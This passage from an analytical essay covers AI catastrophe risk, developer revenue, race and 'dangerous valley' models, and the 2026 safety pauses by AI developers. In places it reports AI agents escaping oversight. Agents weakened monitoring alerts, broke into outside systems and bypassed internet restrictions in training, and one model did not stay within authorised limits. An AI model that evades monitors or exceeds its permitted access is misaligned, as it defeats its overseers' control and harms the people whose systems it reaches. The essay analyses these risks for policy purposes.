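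The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, from an accumulative one, in which problems such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic instability interact and weaken a society over time. A shock that the society could once have survived then causes an irreversible collapse. Judging each problem separately would underestimate the danger because the problems make each other worse. For example, a cyberattack on a power grid does more damage in a country where people no longer trust official announcements.

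Critics doubt that people would let this happen. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote in an online reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* that he found its scenario implausible if developers could easily make each AI follow its designers' intentions. People could then ask their own AI systems to look after their interests, warn them if they were losing influence and bargain for them. A shareholder with a faithful and very capable AI adviser might have more control over a company than shareholders do today.

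That reply is strongest for people who own something or have votes that count. A person with no savings, in a country whose rulers no longer need workers or soldiers, could have a perfectly loyal AI and still have little to bargain with. The reply also depends heavily on the alignment tax being small, which is disputed.

Another objection is that slow changes give people time to respond. Societies have passed laws on pollution, factory safety and child labour after the damage became visible. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that this case could be different, because the institutions that would have to respond are losing their reasons to do so. Either side could be right. The evidence is mainly historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives, so it is much weaker than the evidence on misjudged settings, though the possible harm is far greater.

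Sorting individual deployments more accurately helps least with this danger, because every deployment may already be in the right tier. Similarly, fish stocks can collapse even when each boat takes a reasonable catch, so regulators count the fish and limit the total catch. For AI, the equivalent would be to track measures such as the share of income that goes to human workers or the share of government decisions that a person could realistically overturn, and to agree in advance what to do if they fall too far. Kulveit and colleagues also call for measures of human influence, but nobody yet knows which ones would give warning early enough, or how low they could safely fall.

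## Whether the most valuable uses are the risky ones, and what competition does

A developer that could perfectly separate its dangerous deployments from its safe ones would still have to decide whether to give up the dangerous ones. That decision is harder if they provide most of the value, and harder still if a competitor would take over whatever the developer gave up.

### What customers pay for

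The best public figures come from Anthropic, which filed an S-1, the prospectus required to sell shares publicly in the United States, in October 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. About 80% of it came from customers who pay for Claude based on usage.

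These figures don't divide revenue by task, so the evidence that ordinary work brings in most of it is indirect. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) credits Anthropic's early focus on coding with attracting a steady stream of business customers. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of growth, with annualized sales above $2.5 billion in February. That was only about 13% of Anthropic's revenue at the time, but programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and heavy use brings in more revenue when customers pay by use. Coding and office work probably bring in most of the income, though no published figure confirms it.

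Anthropic can evidently sell a great deal of AI without offering everyone the abilities it restricts. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) puts the company's revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and, according to press reports, $16.8 billion in the third. Fable 5 was on sale throughout the third quarter with its restrictions on biology and cyberattacks, and revenue still rose by 45%.

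Growth did slow, however. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), called thezvi in earlier sections, suggests several reasons, including unpopular Opus models, strong competition from GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's rule that it keeps Fable users' data. If he is right about the data rule, a safeguard that applied to every customer may have hurt sales more than the classifiers that blocked biologists.

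Ordinary work isn't always low-risk either. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change throughout a 50-million-line program in one day, work that would have taken a team over two months by hand. The job needed no knowledge of viruses or hacking, but a mistake in a payments company's software could cost many people money. The job belongs with the tasks that Chawla and colleagues' raters scored as high-reward and medium-risk.

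The S-1 also contains a rare estimate of revenue from customers who broke the rules. The Indian Express reports that 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is about $1.7–2.3 billion, based on the revenue figures above. Some of those customers may have done nothing dangerous, and the estimate leaves out violators Anthropic never caught. But this revenue gives the company a financial reason to enforce its rules slowly, since it keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them.

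### Drugs and software flaws

The case that the most valuable uses are risky rests on what AI could do in medicine and security. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5. The company says the model, working with protein design software but without human help, matched or beat skilled people at designing proteins that could become drugs. It chose where on the target the protein should attach, ran the software and recovered from failures. It produced strong candidates for nine of 14 targets. The company also says the model worked largely alone for over a week on a genomics project covering 138 animal species, and produced a system that was 100 times smaller than one recently published in *Science* and outperformed it.

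Most drug candidates fail in later tests, and Anthropic hadn't published the genomics results when it made these claims. The Decoder adds that researchers disagree about whether language models can consistently come up with novel scientific hypotheses, as Anthropic says Mythos 5 does. A laboratory working independently on the same problem corroborated one of the model's hypotheses, about a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the model's hypotheses are correct.

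Anthropic said at launch that Mythos 5 had the strongest security abilities of any model in the world and that its partners were using such models to protect critical software. AISI's tests of the earlier Mythos Preview make the claim about ability credible, but they don't measure how much damage the partners prevented. Anthropic evidently still considers these abilities too dangerous for general sale, since according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it offers the newer model only to vetted organisations.

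Revenue is a poor measure of value in these fields. Suppose a laboratory pays €50,000 to use a model that helps it find a drug worth €500 million to patients (both figures are invented). The developer earns less from this than from a few hundred office subscriptions. If it blocked the laboratory's use, it would lose almost no revenue, but patients would lose a lot. Revenue would also fail to reflect most of the harm if someone used the model to make a weapon. A developer guided by revenue alone could therefore be too strict with medicine and too lax with a profitable but harmful product.

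Whether the most valuable uses are the risky ones depends on whether we mean value to customers or to society. Most of what customers pay for today seems to be ordinary work, which supports the view that useful deployments can be fairly safe. But some of the largest possible benefits to society are in biology and security, where the same knowledge can do great harm.

### Internal deployment

Developers also use their own models to build better models. This internal deployment is the hardest case for any scheme that restricts only dangerous uses. Fable 5's classifiers flag customers who ask for help building advanced AI, but Anthropic's staff do that work with Claude every day. Identity checks and trusted access don't help here, because the users are already employees.

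The developers report that this use is growing quickly. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

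There are good reasons to discount these figures somewhat. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the OpenAI agents' successful tasks that took four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This suggests that agents can carry out research more reliably than they can judge its quality, though two cases are limited evidence and newer models might do better.

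A large share of code doesn't imply an equally large gain in output either. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The work that AI doesn't speed up also limits the gain. If Claude led 26% of the work and finished that part instantly, while the rest took as long as before, the whole would finish only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. With a 90% share, it would finish ten times as fast.

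The growing share of research that Claude leads also weakens Gooen's argument that expensive safeguards are affordable if few tasks need them. Suppose every task that Claude leads needs safeguards that make it ten times as expensive. If Claude leads 26% of the work, research would cost 1 + 0.26 × 9 = 3.34 times as much by his formula. Many of these tasks are probably harmless, and a developer could protect only the ones that touch training, monitoring or security. But it would then have to keep Claude's other work away from those systems. OpenAI's agents have already weakened alerts from a monitoring system while doing internal coding tasks.

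Leike thought that developers could accept a large safety tax on internal work because it doesn't compete for customers. That was more plausible when internal AI was a convenience. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. If so, internal deployment now affects competition more than most products do. The third view, that the most valuable abilities are also the dangerous ones, fits this use best.

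### A race between two developers

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of how competition changes the choice. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. For any given amount, more safety therefore means less performance. The model has four parts:

- performance: p = B × Xₚ^β
- safety: s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)
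- developer 1's chance of winning: p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)
- chance of no disaster: s₁ / (1 + s₁) × s₂ / (1 + s₂)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the computing power that a developer uses for performance and safety, A and B measure how productive that computing power is, and α and β measure how fast the results grow with it. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 10 means ten to one. The exponent θ matters most. If it is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe, and a high θ means a large safety tax.

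The winner gets a prize of 1 if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses a further amount d. Both also pay for their computing power.

To see the incentive, suppose each developer buys 100 units. A careful one spends 50 on safety and 50 on performance, and a rushed one spends 20 on safety and 80 on performance. Let A = 10, B = 1, α = β = ½, θ = 1 and d = 0, and count the prize as 100. Leaving out the cost of computing, which is the same in every case, the equations give:

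| | Developer 1 expects | Developer 2 expects | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 41.3 | 41.3 | 17% |
| 1 rushes, 2 is careful | 42.3 | 33.4 | 24% |
| Both rush | 34.7 | 34.7 | 31% |

Each developer gains slightly by rushing, whatever the other does. But if both rush, the chance of disaster is almost double what it would be if both were careful, and both are worse off. An agreement could help them even if neither cared about anyone else.

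This result depends on how much of the harm from a disaster falls on the developers. If each developer also lost 25 in a disaster, being careful would be the better choice whatever the other did. A company that expects lawsuits, new laws or its own destruction therefore behaves differently from one that expects only to miss out on the prize.

Jensen and colleagues let the developers choose any amounts and found that, when the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes the world safer only if α > θβ. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = ½, the odds of avoiding disaster improve by about 19% when θ is ½ and fall by about 29% when θ is 2. Making computing more expensive, or slowing development in some other way, helps only if α < θβ.

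They also found that a modest subsidy to the more careful developer can backfire by leading its competitor to cut corners to catch up. In the model, a subsidy large enough to put one developer far ahead does make the outcome safe, because the leader can stop worrying about the race and spend on safety. But this guarantee fails if the leader wants powerful AI as soon as possible as well as wanting to win. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary for general readers, Jensen concludes that it would probably be much better to attach conditions to subsidies, for example by giving a discount to developers that pass a safety audit.

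The team couldn't prove most of these claims mathematically, so they solved the model for many sets of values and checked that each claim held. Developers in the model choose once, can't drop out or make agreements, and compete for a prize that only one can win, whereas real developers share a market and can change course after a warning. Some customers also want safety enough to pay for it, so θ could be low or even negative. We can use the model to see which facts matter, but not to estimate how large the real danger is.

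### The dangerous valley

Competition isn't the only reason why a private choice can go wrong. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a "dangerous valley" between a system so unsafe that its developer won't deploy it and one safe enough that everyone benefits. In between, the system is safe enough for the developer to profit from but too dangerous for society. This happens when the chance of catastrophe falls in the following range:

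society's benefit / society's loss < chance of catastrophe < developer's benefit / developer's loss

Suppose a deployment is worth €1 billion to the developer and €3 billion to society as a whole. A catastrophe would cost the developer €10 billion, which is everything it has, and society €1,000 billion. The developer will deploy if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society benefits only if it is below 0.3%. Better safety work then has these effects (all figures are invented):

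| Chance of catastrophe | Does the developer deploy? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 0 |
| 5% | Yes | −€47 billion |
| 0.1% | Yes | +€2 billion |

Cutting the risk from 20% to 5% makes society much worse off, because the system now leaves the laboratory.

The argument holds only if the developer would hold back at 20%. If it would have deployed anyway, perhaps because a rival was about to, the same safety work would be very valuable, cutting the expected loss from €197 billion to €47 billion. The argument also depends on the developer not paying for most of the harm it causes. Guest and colleagues further assume that the developer estimates the risk fairly accurately, although they note that a developer that misjudges the risk could enter the valley without realising it.

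Fable 5 shows that part of the mechanism is real. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, and stronger classifiers then led directly to the wider release of Fable 5, a model of the same class. But the classifiers may have lowered the risk enough for society to benefit as well, so Fable 5 wasn't necessarily in the valley.

Guest and colleagues still expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if measures are in place to prevent dangerous deployments. They suggest licences that let a regulator block deployments that are too risky for society, and better security so that reckless groups can't steal a model and deploy it. The valley also exists before release, when a company decides whether to start or continue training, and a licence that covers only products wouldn't apply to that decision.

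### What the developers did in 2026

The simple race in the table predicts that no developer will slow down alone, and in February Anthropic moved in that direction. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Jensen and colleagues' model offers a reason for that condition, since a developer far ahead of the others can do more for safety without falling behind.

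Several developers slowed down unilaterally after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. In August, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its models for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic also delayed the initial training of a new advanced model by more than a month to protect it better against theft.

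OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

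These decisions are evidence against the bleakest version of the race, in which no developer ever gives up speed. But they fit the version in which a disaster badly hurts the developer. The break-ins had made the danger visible and brought lawsuits and investigations, so developers had more to lose by being careless. The pauses that ended were short, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year, or stop because of a danger that had not yet caused it embarrassment.

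Some leaders then called for a slowdown that would apply to everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had also delayed a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

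The companies had therefore agreed on the part that slows them down least. Mowshowitz concludes from the October S-1 that Anthropic still won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. We would expect this from the race table, where each developer would rather both be careful than both rush, but loses if it is careful alone. Evaluators could still make a later agreement easier, because they could see internal deployment, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust.

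Shelving one model didn't end the series. By December, AISI was testing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What the pauses cost

No developer has published the full cost of its pauses, but the available figures suggest that short ones did little visible damage to sales. The Business Times reported an annual revenue rate of over $40 billion for OpenAI in mid-August. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relied on unnamed sources for its estimate in late September. Even if both figures are right, they may measure slightly different things, and sales might have grown faster without the pause.

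A developer that pauses training still has to pay its largest bills. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $269 billion, over periods that Daily Sabah reports as seven to ten years. Spread evenly, that is around $2–3 billion a month, and Anthropic owes most of it even if it doesn't use the computers.

A company that pauses training may not have to leave its computers idle. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and its statement that demand has historically exceeded capacity. If that holds, computers freed by a pause can serve customers, and the company loses mainly time. The lost time could still be expensive. Anthropic tells investors that it needs increasingly capable models to attract customers, and that stronger safeguards can delay those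 models.

Pausing the use of AI agents inside the company is different, because it also slows the staff who rely on them. This slowdown will grow if Claude leads more of the research, so later pauses may delay work more than those of 2026 did.

### The risk of waiting

Delay can also be dangerous. Gan separates two kinds of risk. State risk builds up every month that people use a model, because each month brings new chances for misuse or for the model to act against its instructions. Step risk comes from each increase in capability, however quickly it happens. Slower progress adds months of state risk, and it reduces step risk only if people use the time to make the next step safer.

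Suppose today's models carry a 1% chance of catastrophe per month and the next generation adds a one-time 20% chance. Spending six more months with today's models during a pause adds about a 6% risk. If safety research during the pause halves the later risk to 10%, the total risk is about 15%, compared with 20% without a pause. If the research lowers the later risk only to 18%, the total rises to about 23%. On these invented figures, the pause is worthwhile only if it brings the later risk below about 15%.

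Waiting also delays drugs for patients and tools for defenders, and attackers may get those tools elsewhere. A careful developer that waits may lose its lead to a reckless one, which is the main worry of the "rushed reasonable developer" in Shlegeris's model. These are stronger arguments against one company pausing alone than against everyone slowing down together, although a joint slowdown would still delay the benefits.

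A developer can also make AI safer without slowing its progress, by taking computing power from customers instead of from research on stronger models. Gan compares the two sources in a scenario where a developer starts with 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 5% on safety and 45% on customers, and faces an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. If customers give up about two months' worth of services and the developer uses the computing power for safety early, the chance falls to 51%. Starting from an assumed 25%, it falls to 14%. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well lowers either result by less than one further percentage point.

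These numbers follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The conclusion also depends on how a developer uses its computing power. In Gan's scenario, once capability research takes up more than about 64% of that power, slowing this research becomes the better way to free up computing for safety. According to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, Gan finds it better to take the next unit of safety computing from work on stronger models than from the people using the current ones.
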